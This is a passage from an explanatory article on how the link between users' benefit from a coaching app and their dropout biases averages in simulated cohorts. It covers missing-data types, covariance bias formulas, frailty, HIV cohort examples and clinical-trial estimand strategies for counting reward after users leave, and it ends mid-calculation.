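# Correlation between treatment response and dropout in simulated cohorts

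## What is a simulated cohort, and why must it assume something about who leaves?

A simulated cohort is a set of artificial users, each with its own parameters, on which developers train or test a coaching policy. The policy is the rule a coach uses to choose what to do for a user at each decision point. The coach is usually software, either a reinforcement-learning system, which learns from a numerical reward which actions work well, or a language model that holds a conversation. Developers use simulated cohorts because real studies are slow and small. In *StepCountJITAI*, Karine and Marlin (2024) describe behavioural trials that run for weeks or months and allow only a few interactions with each participant per day, which is too little data for algorithms that learn over many repeated runs.

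Suppose a team tests a walking app's coach on 1,000 artificial users for twelve simulated weeks. By the end, 700 have left, and the team reports the mean reward of the other 300, say 900 extra steps a day. This is the active-user average. The enrolled-user average covers all 1,000, and computing it requires a rule for what counts after a user leaves. The two averages can differ widely, and which is higher depends largely on whether the 700 were the people the coach was helping least or most. The figure of 900 is compatible with either case. Whoever wrote the simulator determined which case applies, perhaps without noticing.

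### The parts of a simulator

A simulator of this kind has six parts. User parameters stay fixed during a run and differ between users. They describe how much someone walks without prompting, how strongly a prompt affects them, and how much interruption they tolerate. The state is whatever changes from one period to the next, such as stress or weariness with messages. The action is what the coach does. The reward is the number the policy should increase. A transition rule computes the next state from the current state and the action, and a leaving rule determines whether the user stays for the next period.

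Karine and Marlin's simulator is small enough to show all six. Its simulated participant is in one of two contexts, such as stressed or not stressed. The coach can stay silent, send a generic message, or send a message tailored to either context, and the reward is the participant's step count. Every message raises the participant's habituation level, which ranges from 0 to 1, and silence lowers it. The higher the level, the fewer extra steps a message produces. A message tailored to the wrong context adds 0.4 by default to the participant's disengagement risk, while a correctly tailored one cuts that risk by a tenth. Once the risk passes a preset threshold, the episode ends and all later rewards are zero. The user parameters are the rates at which habituation and disengagement risk build up, which vary between participants.

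Other leaving rules use chance instead of a threshold. They give each user a dropout hazard, which is the probability that a user who is still active leaves in the next period. If a user has the same hazard *h* every week, the chance of still being active after *t* weeks is (1 − *h*)^*t*. If every user has a weekly hazard of about 9.5%, roughly 300 of 1,000 users are still active after twelve weeks, as in the example.

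### Benefit, improvement and the sign of the link

Suppose one user walks 2,000 more steps a day in week 12 than in week 1. That is improvement, the observed change, whatever caused it. If spring arrived in the meantime and the same person would have added 1,500 steps without any coach, the benefit is 500. In symbols, with *Y* for the outcome at week 12,

benefit = *Y*(with coaching) − *Y*(without coaching).

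A simulator can compute each user's benefit exactly, because its author can run the same artificial user twice on the same random draws, once with the coach and once without. A real study with a randomised control group can estimate only the average benefit, and one without controls cannot estimate even that. *Implementation and real-world feasibility of a digital psoriasis self-management app*, a twelve-month study with no control group, lists the rival explanations it could not exclude: regression to the mean (people who start at a bad extreme tend to drift back), extra clinical attention, and the drugs the patients were taking.

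The response–dropout dependence is the statistical link between benefit and dropout hazard across users. It is negative when users who benefit less leave sooner, and positive when they leave later. "People who benefit stay longer" sounds like a positive relationship but describes a negative one, because the dependence relates benefit to leaving. Most published studies relate leaving to improvement, which they can observe, so applying their findings to benefit requires an argument about what would have happened without treatment.

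### What counts as leaving, and how many people leave

*The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) distinguishes nonusage attrition, in which people stop using the application, from dropout attrition, in which they stop returning the study's questionnaires. Eysenbach expected the second to follow the first, since both come from losing interest. Their rates can still differ greatly. In a trial of MoodGYM, a web program for depression, researchers followed up 74.7% of the MoodGYM group after six weeks, but only 22.5% completed all five modules. The two are also linked in individuals. In the trial reported in *Evaluating a Mobile Health Intervention (GUIDE App) for First Responders*, the few participants who skipped the final assessment had used the app far less than the others.

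A coaching simulator needs to model the first kind of leaving, because a coach can't help someone who has deleted the app. Trials mostly record the second kind. Liu, Torous and colleagues pooled 79 randomised trials of apps for depression and anxiety in *JAMA Psychiatry* in November 2025. HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025) reports that they found attrition of 18.6% after treatment and 28.4% at follow-up. Psychiatric News' *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025) describes the 18.6% as the share of participants who did not complete a post-trial follow-up, so it counts missed questionnaires.

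Dropout varies widely around these averages, with intervals of 2.4% to 68.3% after treatment and 3.0% to 83.7% at follow-up. HCPLive labels the first a confidence interval and the second a prediction interval, which is the range where the result of a new trial would probably fall. The first is so wide that it is almost certainly a prediction interval too. A developer who sets a simulator's dropout to 18.6% is therefore choosing one value from a very wide range. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* covers more trials (169) and reports higher weighted dropout, 28.0% in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups, at about six weeks on average.

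Use of the apps falls off faster, even inside trials. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* cites trials in which as many as 70% of participants disengaged within a few weeks. *When and Why Adults Abandon Lifestyle Behavior and Mental Health Mobile Apps* (Kidman, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) looked outside trials, where no one screens users or phones them, and found that a median of about 70% stopped within the first 100 days, with the steepest drop at the start.

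The choice between these figures changes the simulated cohort a good deal. If the hazard were constant, about 520 of 1,000 users would remain at week 12 using the 28.0% from trial questionnaires, and about 360 using Kidman and colleagues' figure. The second number depends on how dropout is defined, since the studies they reviewed counted a user as gone after 7 days, 14 days, or four weeks without use. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, 2026) reported an average gap of 12.8 days between sessions among paying users who came back at least once, so a seven-day rule would have counted some of them as gone while they were still customers.

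### Missing at random and missing not at random

Once a user has gone, the outcomes that would have come next are missing, and statisticians classify missing data by what the missingness depends on. Data are missing at random (MAR) when leaving depends only on what has been recorded so far:

P(leave next | recorded history and everything unrecorded) = P(leave next | recorded history).

The name misleads many readers, since dropout under MAR can be highly predictable. Suppose users of the walking app are twice as likely to delete it if their logs show three weeks of falling step counts. Dropout is still MAR as long as, among users with identical logs, those who leave would have walked as much the following week as those who stay.

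Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when leaving also depends on something unrecorded, such as the outcome that would have come next. *When Missing Data Speak* describes a patient who stops logging mood because it has become worse than anything in the record. In a mood coach's data, that user's last entry looks tolerable and the bad week is missing. *Implementing response-adaptive designs when responses are missing* treats MNAR as likely in digital-health trials because people in a stop-smoking trial may engage less if they are still smoking.

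A plain average over active users can be biased even under MAR. If people leave because their step counts fall, the users who remain will tend to be those who were doing better, even though the logs fully explain who left. Under MAR, an analyst can correct for this by using the logs to reweight the users who stayed or to model what the others would have done. Under MNAR, the logs alone are not enough for a correction, and the analyst has to add an assumption from outside the data.

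Whoever builds a simulator has access to every variable in it. Whether its dropout is MAR or MNAR depends on which of those variables the builder passes on to the coach and the analyst. *Trial arm outcome variance difference after dropout* similarly defines the categories relative to a particular analysis model and the variables in it. Hiding the stress variable from the analyst can change the dropout from MAR to MNAR, even though the same artificial users leave in the same weeks.

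### Four ways a link can arise

A lasting trait can affect both how much people benefit and whether they leave. Severe illness may be one such trait. *Reasons for non-participation and dropout in a longitudinal study* followed psychiatric outpatients who had been offered a support app, and 6 of the 17 who dropped out said their health complaints were too severe. If such patients also gain less from an app, the dependence between benefit and leaving is negative. Other traits can push it towards positive. For example, someone who already walks a great deal has little to gain from a walking coach but may keep the app for years to look at the charts.

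Statisticians call a user's unobserved, lasting tendency to leave sooner or later than others frailty. Differences in frailty alone can produce the steep early losses that Kidman and colleagues describe. Suppose half the users have a weekly hazard of 20% and half have a weekly hazard of 4%. The group's hazard is 12% in the first week and under 6% after week 12 because most of the high-hazard users have left, even though no individual's hazard has changed. A falling dropout curve is therefore weak evidence that users grow attached to a coach.

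Response can also change whether people want to stay. Kidman and colleagues found that some people abandoned health apps because of "poor app effectiveness", while others left because they had achieved their fitness goal. The first reason would make dropout more common among people who benefit less, and the second among people who benefit more. McAlister's study gives some support to the idea that satisfied users return: each extra point on a five-point satisfaction rating was associated with 1.35 times the odds of another session. That analysis was exploratory, the study was linked to a company, and users had rated only 58% of sessions. Satisfaction also differs from benefit, because users cannot know how they would have done without the coach. They react to improvement, or to how the conversation felt. A walker who got fitter because it was spring may leave with the goal achieved, having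 gained almost nothing from the coach.

Some causes of both poor response and dropout are temporary. A deadline at work, for example, cuts into walking and makes the daily prompt a nuisance, so for some weeks the user gains little and is also close to quitting. Kidman and colleagues list fading motivation and the time it takes to enter data, and 4 of the 17 outpatients said they had no time. A simulator that holds every parameter fixed for twelve weeks will miss these temporary effects. The distinction also matters to a coach, because it may be worth waiting out a bad fortnight but not a fixed trait.

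The remaining source of dependence between response and dropout is the coach's own actions, so the dependence is partly a product of the policy being tested. Notifications annoyed people into leaving, both in the studies Kidman and colleagues reviewed and among the outpatients. In Karine and Marlin's simulator, a badly tailored message adds no steps and raises the risk that the user leaves. A coach that learns who responds to prompts, and so prompts those users most, may wear out the people it helps. This would create a positive dependence that would not exist under a coach that prompts less. A developer therefore cannot safely measure the dependence under one coach and reuse the number for another.

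All four can operate at once, with different signs, and partly cancel. An overall dependence near zero could come from several strong mechanisms.

### Drawing the two independently

The obvious way to avoid taking a position is to draw each user's benefit and hazard independently from separate distributions. Developers can find evidence for each distribution, since trials give an average benefit and usage logs give a retention curve, but neither source shows which benefits go with which hazards.

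If 500 of the 1,000 walkers would gain 1,000 steps a day for as long as they used the coach, and the other 500 would gain nothing, the 300 who remain at week 12 could include anywhere from 0 to 300 gainers. The retention curve and the average benefit across the whole cohort would be the same in every case. Drawing response and dropout independently puts the number at about 150, which assumes that the people the coach helps leave at the same rate as the people it doesn't. That assumption needs as much evidence as one that put the number at 80 or 220.

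Trials of real apps make the same assumption. *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"* reports an 18-month trial that lost 41.7% of its intervention group and 37.5% of its control group. It describes its main estimates as unbiased "assuming that dropout occurred randomly", but also reports that those who dropped out differed in age, cognitive decline and carer burden from those who stayed.

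## How does a link between benefit and leaving bias the average over active users?

An average over the remaining users weights each kind of user by its chance of having stayed. This biases the average only if that chance is related to benefit, and the size of the bias can then be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### The covariance identity

Let B be a user's benefit per week, fixed for the whole run, and let S_t(B) be the probability that a user with benefit B is still active after t weeks. Write E for the mean over everyone who enrolled. In a large cohort, the average benefit among active users is

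E[B | active at t] = E[B × S_t(B)] / E[S_t(B)].

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so the numerator equals E[B] × E[S_t(B)] + Cov(B, S_t(B)). Dividing through gives

E[B | active at t] = E[B] + Cov(B, S_t(B)) / E[S_t(B)].

E[B] is the mean benefit over all enrolled users while they have the coach. How to count benefit once they no longer have it is a separate choice. The remaining term is the bias. If people who benefit more stay longer (a negative response–dropout dependence), B and S_t(B) rise together, so the covariance is positive and the active-user average is too high. If they leave sooner, the covariance is negative and the average is too low. The denominator is the share of the cohort still active, so the same covariance produces a larger bias when 10% of the cohort remains than when 90% does.

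Survey statisticians have long used a formula of this kind for the bias that arises when some people don't answer a questionnaire. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit a version to Bethlehem and point out that the covariance is hard to estimate because it requires answers from the people who did not respond. A developer with only an app's usage logs has the same problem, but someone who writes a simulator can compute the bias in a line or two of code.

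### A cohort of two types

Suppose a cohort has 1,000 users. Half are responders, who have a benefit of 1, which could stand for 1,000 extra steps a day. The other half have a benefit of 0. The weekly hazard of leaving is 5% for responders and 15% for the rest. Everyone is active during week 1, and users leave only at the end of a week.

After twelve weeks, 0.95^12, or 54%, of the responders remain (270 people), as do 0.85^12, or 14%, of the non-responders (71 people). The active-user average is therefore 270/341 = 0.79, which is 0.29 above the true average of 0.50. The identity gives the same bias. The mean of S_t(B) is 0.341 and its covariance with benefit is 0.0995, so the bias is 0.0995/0.341 = 0.29.

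With the hazards swapped, responders leave at 15% a week and the others at 5%. The number of users left is still 341, but only 71 of them are responders, so the average falls to 0.21. If both groups leave at the same rate, the average stays at 0.50, whatever that rate is.

| Weeks elapsed | Users still active | Average hazard in the next week | Active-user average, responders leave at 5% | Active-user average, responders leave at 15% |
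|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 668 | 8.9% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 468 | 7.9% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 341 | 7.1% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 26 | 139 | 5.5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 52 | 35 | 5.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The coach helps half the people who sign up, and the retention curve is the same whichever group leaves faster. But if the users it doesn't help leave faster, the average over active users at the end of the year looks as if the coach helps everybody. If the users it helps leave faster, it looks as if the coach helps nobody.

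Remaining users can differ from the cohort even when the covariance between benefit and leaving is zero. Suppose benefits of 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, and users with a benefit of 1 leave at 5% a week while the others leave at 15%. The average benefit among active users stays at the correct value of 1. But after twelve weeks, users with a benefit of 1 make up 66% of active users instead of 33%, so an estimate based on active users would make the coach's benefits look much more even than they are.

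### How fast the bias grows

The bias builds up gradually, and its rate of growth has a simple form. Let h(B) be the hazard of a user with benefit B. In continuous time S_t(B) shrinks at the rate h(B) × S_t(B). Differentiating the ratio E[B × S_t(B)] / E[S_t(B)] and collecting terms gives

d/dt E[B | active at t] = −(E_t[B × h] − E_t[B] × E_t[h]) = −Cov_t(B, h),

where the subscript t marks averages over the users still active at that moment. The active-user average drifts at minus the covariance of benefit and hazard among those who remain.

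When departures happen once a week, the exact counterpart is a weekly change of −Cov_t(B, h) divided by one minus the average hazard. In the two-type cohort the covariance starts at −0.025 and the average hazard at 10%, so the average rises by 0.025/0.90, or 0.028, in the first week. By the twelfth week selection has left the remaining users more alike, so the covariance has shrunk to −0.0176 and the weekly rise to 0.019.

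This is a special case of a more general result in demography. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, prove that the change in any population average equals the average change in its members plus a covariance term for the changing mix of members. In their example from the 1980s, life expectancy within countries rose by an average of 0.31 years per calendar year, but world life expectancy rose by only 0.26, because countries where people lived longer tended to have slower population growth. Vaupel and Zhang (2010), in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, trace a discrete form of the equation to George Price, who devised it in 1970 to analyse genetic change.

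For a coach whose effect wears off or builds up, the decomposition reads

change in active-user average = average change in benefit among active users − Cov_t(B, h).

The two terms can cancel. Suppose the responders in the two-type cohort gradually stop noticing the prompts, so that their benefit falls from 1 to 0.63 over the twelve weeks. The active-user average can then remain at 0.50 throughout, because selection raises the responders' share of active users as fast as each responder's benefit falls. Had all 1,000 users stayed, the average would have dropped to 0.32. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give a biological example: if the fatter animals of a species die sooner, four-year-olds may weigh about the same on average as three-year-olds even though every surviving animal has gained weight.

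### Pooling all the active weeks

Developers rarely report week 12 alone. A log usually has one row per user per active week, and a quick way to summarize it is to average the reward column. Over twelve weeks, an average responder contributes 9.19 rows and an average user of the other type contributes 5.72. The pooled average is therefore 9.19/(9.19 + 5.72) = 0.62, which is closer to the truth than the week 12 average of 0.79 but still too high.

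The identity also applies to this case, with a different weight. Vaupel and Zhang show in *The difference between alternative averages* that two weighted averages of the same variable differ by the covariance between the variable and the ratio of the weights, divided by the mean of that ratio. Here, one average weights all enrolled users equally, and the other weights each user by L(B), the expected number of active weeks. The bias is therefore Cov(B, L(B)) / E[L(B)] = 0.87/7.46 = 0.12.

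Pooling the weeks dilutes the bias because most of the rows come from early weeks, when selection has had little effect. Week 1 includes everybody and has an average of exactly 0.50. The first four weeks supply 46% of all rows, with an average of 0.54, while the last four supply 22%, with an average of 0.74. But every week after the first has an average above 0.50, so any pooled average that includes a later week is also above 0.50.

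Running the simulation longer weakens the dilution. The pooled average is 0.74 over 52 weeks and can never pass 0.75, because responders last 20 weeks on average and other users last 6.7, and 20/26.7 is 0.75. Averaging the twelve weekly means, which gives each week equal weight regardless of how many users it contains, gives 0.64.

Another summary averages each user's benefit over their active weeks, then averages those means across all 1,000 users. In the two-type cohort this gives 0.50, because each user counts once. The method avoids the bias only because each user's benefit stays the same from week to week. If a coach takes a month to have any effect, users who leave in week 2 contribute only weeks before the effect begins, and the overall average mixes short and long exposures in proportions that depend on who left.

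### Why the dropout rate falls on its own

The third column of the table shows the average hazard falling from 10.0% to 5.0%, although no user's hazard ever moves. This is the frailty effect from the previous section, and the rate form gives its size. Putting the hazard itself in the place of benefit turns the covariance into a variance. Vaupel and Zhang's attrition paper proves the result in continuous time:

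change in the average hazard = average change in individual hazards − variance of the hazards.

If nobody's own hazard changes, the average hazard must fall for as long as the remaining users' hazards differ, because a variance can't be negative. The proof requires no particular distribution of hazards.

Vaupel and Yashin apply the point to released convicts, ex-smokers and recovering alcoholics, whose relapse rates decline with time. The decline may mean that abstinence gets easier, or only that the people most likely to relapse have already done so.

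The average hazard can fall while every individual hazard rises. Vaupel and Zhang's 2010 paper gives an example from first births. Half the childless women in a cohort are married, with a birth rate of 0.5, and half are unmarried, with a rate of 0.1. Both rates are rising by 0.02 a year, but their variance of 0.04 is subtracted from that increase, so the cohort's rate falls by 0.02 a year. In the two-type cohort, the variance of the weekly hazards starts at 0.0025. Even if every user were tiring of the coach, with a hazard rising by up to about a quarter of a percentage point a week, the cohort's dropout rate would still fall at first.

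Differences in hazard bias the average benefit only if they are correlated with benefit. If half the responders and half the other users had a hazard of 5%, and the rest of each group had a hazard of 15%, the second and third columns of the table would be unchanged and the active-user average would be 0.50 throughout.

A control group does not prevent these distortions, because they start after randomisation. Suppose that 15% of users would leave each week without a coach, and that the coach cuts this rate to 5% for responders but does not change it for anyone else. In week 1 the coached group's dropout rate is 10%, five points below the control group's. After twelve weeks it is 7.1%, nearly eight points below. The coach seems to be getting better at keeping people, though its effect on each person is constant. Vaupel and Yashin describe this problem in medical trials, as well as the opposite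 one. When a treatment helps only the frail, the frail leave both groups first, so robust people come to dominate each group and a constant effect appears to fade to nothing.

### When benefit varies continuously

Normally distributed benefits are more realistic than benefits that take only two values, and this case still has an exact answer. Each user has a benefit B, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a constant hazard of leaving that depends linearly on B, h = λ + γB. If γ is negative, people who benefit more are less likely to leave.

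Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, set out the general rule for who is left: the density of a trait among survivors is its original density multiplied by the survival probability at that value of the trait and divided by the average survival probability. Here a user with benefit B is still active after t weeks with probability exp(−(λ + γB)t). Multiplying that by the normal density gives something proportional to

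exp(−(B − μ)²/(2σ²) − γtB),

and completing the square turns it into another normal density, with the same variance σ² and a shifted mean:

E[B | active at t] = μ − γσ²t.

The rate form gives the same result because the covariance of B with λ + γB is γσ² and the variance σ² stays constant. The bias therefore grows linearly, whereas in the two-type cohort it levels off once nearly all the remaining users are responders.

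The formula holds only while hazards stay positive. A normal distribution has no limits, so a few users always have a benefit extreme enough to make λ + γB negative, which would mean a survival probability above 1. Suppose the average hazard is 10% a week, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. At the start, 0.6% of users have a negative hazard, which hardly matters. But those users never leave, so under the formula they make up 2.2% of the active cohort after twelve weeks, and by week 63 the average hazard itself is negative.

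A gamma distribution avoids the problem because it allows only positive values. Vaupel and Missov give the average frailty among survivors for that case, which implies that an average hazard starting at m falls to m/(1 + cmt) by time t, where c is the squared ratio of the hazards' standard deviation to their mean. This example keeps the 10% average and 4-point spread, and assumes that benefit falls linearly as hazard rises and has a standard deviation of 500 steps. The bias after twelve weeks is then 201 steps in the gamma model and 240 in the normal one. After a year, it is 568 in the gamma model and 1,040 in the normal one. The normal formula is good enough for the first few months but greatly overstates the bias over a long run.

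### Why a correlation is not enough

In the normal model hazard is an exact linear function of benefit, so the correlation between them is always −1 or +1. The bias can nonetheless take any value, depending on γ, σ² and t. Adding normal noise to the hazard, so that benefit predicts it imperfectly, gives a more useful version. With ρ for the correlation between benefit and hazard, and σ_B and σ_h for their standard deviations,

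bias after t weeks = −ρ × σ_B × σ_h × t.

In a twelve-week run with a spread of benefit of 500 steps, a correlation of −0.9 and a hazard spread of half a percentage point inflate the average by 27 steps. A correlation of only −0.3 and a hazard spread of 3 points inflate it by 54. A paper that reports a "weak" link between response and dropout therefore hasn't shown that the bias is small. A developer who copies the correlation into a simulator still needs the spread of benefit, the hazard spread and the length of the run to reproduce the bias.

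The correlation between benefit and *being active at week t* is easy to compute from a simulation, but it can also mislead, because it can fall while the bias grows. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) splits the error of a sample average into three factors. Here they are the correlation between benefit and still being active, the standard deviation of benefit, and √((N − n)/n), where n of the N enrolled users remain. In the two-type cohort, the correlation falls from 0.42 at week 12 to 0.19 at week 52, while the bias grows from 0.29 to 0.50. The correlation weakens because so few users of either type are left, which also raises √((N − n)/n) from 1.4 to 5.3.

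Enlarging the cohort doesn't reduce the bias either. Meng's expression depends on the size of the whole cohort only through the proportion remaining. With 341 users left, chance moves the figure of 0.79 by about 0.02 in either direction. Starting with 100,000 users shrinks that variation to about 0.002, but the figure stays at 0.79.

### The same bias in HIV studies

The clearest measurements of this kind of selection come from HIV research in the years when doctors tracked the disease by CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell that the virus destroys. The selection there acts on how fast a patient declines rather than how much treatment helps, but the algebra is the same for any lasting trait linked to leaving.

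Touloumi, Pocock and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of missing data due to selective dropouts in cohort studies*, used data from a clinical trial and a cohort study, together with simulations. When patients whose counts were dropping fastest left sooner, standard methods made the trends look too good in every group compared. Those patients had short follow-up, so they had less weight in the estimated average decline, just as users with no benefit supply fewer rows to a pooled log. The standard methods were random-effects models, which fit a separate line to each patient and are considerably more careful than a plain average over the patients who remain.

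*Impact of missing data due to dropouts on estimates* describes a trial of two HIV drugs in which 52% of patients completed the planned 48 weeks. Patients with lower CD4 counts were 1.77 times as likely to drop out. When the researchers filled in the missing counts by regression, the resulting mean was lower than the observed mean at every follow-up visit in both treatment groups. The filled-in values depend on a model of what the absent patients' counts would have been, so they show the direction of the error more reliably than its size.

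Gras, Geskus and colleagues, in *Has the Rate of CD4 Cell Count Decline before Initiation of Antiretroviral*, compared estimates of CD4 decline in 606 men in the Netherlands who had recently caught HIV. The study followed untreated infection, so leaving mostly meant starting treatment, which 295 men did within four years. A standard model, valid under MAR, estimated a loss of 75 to 77 cells per cubic millimetre a year, regardless of when the men had been infected. Two joint models, which described the counts and the leaving together, gave steeper losses. For men infected between 2003 and 2007, they estimated 90 and 112, so the standard estimate was about 15% lower than one and about a third lower than the other. Neither joint model can be shown to be correct, because each relies on its own untestable assumptions about why people left.

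The gap was smaller for men infected between 1984 and 1995, for whom the joint models gave 83 and 88. Sixty per cent of those men went the full four years without starting treatment or reaching one of the study's other cut-offs, compared with 33% of the 2003–2007 group. Both joint models indicated a faster decline in recently infected men than in those infected earlier, but the standard model showed no difference because leaving was more selective in the later years.

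Even the joint models began with a selected group. Gras and colleagues measured decline from nine months after infection, and of the 261 men infected between 1996 and 2002, they had to exclude 122 who had already started treatment or become too ill. A simulator fitted to users who got through their first month with an app similarly omits those who left earlier, and no correction for later dropout will account for them.

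## What should count as reward after a user leaves?

In the two-type cohort, the average benefit among the 341 users still active after twelve weeks was 0.79. That figure correctly measures how much the coach is helping those users. If all 1,000 users had kept the coach, the average would have been 0.50, so 0.79 overstates that benefit by 0.29. If people lose their whole gain as soon as they leave, the 1,000 who enrolled are now getting an average of 0.27, which 0.50 also overstates.

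An estimate is biased only relative to a stated target. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) make this point about drug trials in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*. They argue that these trials correctly measure the effect of being assigned to a drug, which shrinks when patients stop taking it. Researchers often call this effect "biased towards the null", but Hernán and colleagues say it is too small only as an estimate of what would happen if everyone followed the protocol.

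A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical trials of the same internet programme for depression. Both recruit the same kind of patient, use a waiting list as the control, and take symptoms at eight weeks as the outcome. Trial A records symptoms only while patients are using the programme, then fills in the missing week-8 scores from those records. Trial B gets a week-8 score from everyone, including people who quit. Trial A therefore estimates what the effect would have been if every patient had kept using the programme, while Trial B estimates the effect of giving patients access to it. Because the estimands differ, the two trials could get quite different results even if neither made a calculation error.

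### Leaving as an intercurrent event

The standard vocabulary for these choices comes from the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called E9(R1). The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on technical rules, published it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the same text as guidance in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

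Under E9(R1), an estimand specifies the treatments compared, the population, the variable measured for each person, and the summary taken across people. For the walking coach, these could be the coach versus no coach, everyone who enrolled, daily steps after twelve weeks, and the difference in means. These choices don't settle how to treat intercurrent events, which occur after treatment starts and change what later measurements mean or whether they exist at all. Examples include stopping a drug, death, and, most obviously in a simulated cohort, leaving.

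E9(R1) distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. A patient who stops taking a drug has had an intercurrent event, but data go missing only if the researchers then fail to measure that patient. A simulator can keep computing the steps of an artificial user who has deleted the app. If the log ends when the user leaves, the developer chose to end it, and the value the developer assigns to the empty weeks is part of the estimand.

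### Five strategies applied to one cohort

E9(R1) lists five strategies for handling intercurrent events. Each can be written as a reward rule for a simulated coach, and in the two-type cohort these rules produce different results after twelve weeks.

| Strategy | Rule for the simulated coach | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Keep simulating users after they leave, and count their outcomes | 0.27 to 0.50, depending on how much of the gain lasts |
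| Hypothetical | Switch off the leaving rule | 0.50 |
| Composite | Make leaving part of the outcome | 0.27 if every leaver scores zero |
| While on treatment | Average each user's own weeks up to leaving, then average across users | 0.50 |
| Principal stratum | Keep only users who would still be active if given the coach | 0.79 |

The treatment policy strategy counts everyone's outcome, whether or not they left. The official wording describes the intercurrent event, here the user leaving, both as "irrelevant" to the effect and as part of the treatments being compared. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a list of points for ICH to clarify, objects that these descriptions conflict, since the event may itself affect the outcome. The second description makes more sense for a coach, because anyone who is given an app is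 also given the chance to quit it.

Under the hypothetical strategy, the developer can rerun the simulator with nobody leaving, but still has to specify why users stay. Weary users might keep receiving prompts they have stopped reading, or the developer might remove whatever made them weary. If weariness also reduces the response to a prompt, these two scenarios give different averages. The FDA text similarly says that a drug's effect if all patients had been able to continue is not well defined until someone describes the conditions under which they would have continued.

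A composite outcome might count a user as a success only if they are still active and walking 1,000 extra steps. By that standard, 27% of the cohort succeeds. Of the other 730 users, 429 gained nothing and left, 71 gained nothing and stayed, and 230 were benefiting when they left. Heinrich and colleagues recommend reporting the components of a composite separately, or weighting them, because two programmes with the same failure rate may have failures of very different severity.

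Reinforcement-learning developers often use a numerical composite. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* that designers commonly assign a large negative reward, such as −10 or −100, to events they want an algorithm to avoid. They add that the size of this penalty can change the estimated value considerably. Even a penalty of 1 for each of the 659 leavers would change 0.27 to −0.39, although the coach has made no user worse off.

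A reward of zero after a user leaves may be a prediction that they will go back to walking exactly as much as they would have without the coach, or a judgement that users who have left should not count, however well they are doing. Data on former users could test only the prediction.

The while-on-treatment strategy is easy to confuse with the active-user average. It uses each person's measurements up to the event, "rather than the value at the same fixed timepoint for all subjects", in the FDA's words. It counts everyone once, which gives 0.50 here only because each user's benefit stays the same from week to week. Hernán and colleagues argue that this strategy doesn't define an estimand, because it specifies which data to use but not the causal question.

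The figure of 0.79 is for users who would still be active after twelve weeks if given the coach. A group like this, defined by what its members would do under a given treatment, is called a principal stratum. Researchers can't identify its members in a trial's control group, but they can in a simulation, by running each artificial user with and without the coach.

A stricter stratum includes only users who would stay with the coach and would also stay with the same app without it. Even in a simulator, the average benefit in this stratum depends on how the random draws are made. Suppose everyone leaves the uncoached app at 15% a week. If the simulator uses the same draws for the coached and uncoached runs, 71 responders and 71 others stay in both, and their average benefit is 0.50. With fresh draws for each run, about 38 responders and 10 others stay in both, and the average is 0.79. The weekly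 hazards are identical in the two versions, and no real data could show which is right, because nobody can be observed with and without the coach over the same period. This supports Hernán and colleagues, who consider principal strata of no direct use to decision makers because no one can identify their members in practice.

### Gains that last and gains that fade

To fill in the treatment policy row, a developer has to say what happens to a benefit once the coaching stops. White, Joseph and Best (2017), in *A causal modelling framework for reference-based imputation and tipping point analysis*, provide a model for this, written for trials that stop following patients who stop treatment. Let Y_t(s) be a person's outcome at time t after s periods of treatment and none after that. If D is the number of periods a person actually completes, up to t, the two main targets are

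effect if everyone continues = E[Y_t(t) − Y_t(0)]

effect with leaving as it happens = E[Y_t(D) − Y_t(0)].

The second requires an assumption linking the effect after stopping to the effect at the moment of stopping. White and colleagues offer two one-parameter models for average effects, in which the gain either stays at a constant share or fades exponentially, and a combined model with both parameters:

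gain u weeks after leaving = k₀ × k₁^u × gain at leaving.

Users who leave keep a share k₀ of their gain from treatment, and what remains is then multiplied by k₁ every week. With k₀ = 0, they drop at once to where they would have been without treatment, an assumption called "jump to reference". With both parameters at 1, they keep their whole lead over the untreated group ("copy increments in reference"). Without data from after users leave, the analyst cannot estimate either parameter and has to assume values for both.

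A walker can keep her gain from coaching even if her step count falls after she leaves. Suppose she leaves in June at 9,000 steps a day, 1,000 more than she would have walked on her own. If she would have walked 6,000 in December without ever having had the coach, keeping the full gain puts her at 7,000. Carrying her June figure forward would credit the coach with 3,000 steps a day instead of 1,000. White and colleagues show that carrying the last average forward doesn't fit their model for any choice of parameters.

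In the two-type cohort, only responders have a benefit to keep after leaving. After twelve weeks, 270 responders are still active and 230 have left. If those who left lose the whole benefit, the average across all enrolled users is 270/1,000 = 0.27. If they keep all of it, the average is (270 + 230)/1,000 = 0.50. If they permanently keep half, it is (270 + 115)/1,000 = 0.39.

Fading takes a little more work, because people left at different times. Suppose a gain shrinks by 10% for each week without the coach, with benefits measured in the week after the twelfth round of departures. The 25 responders who left at the end of week 1 have then gone twelve weeks without it and keep 0.9^12, or 28%, of their gain. The 14 who left at the end of week 12 keep 90%. Summing over all twelve groups,

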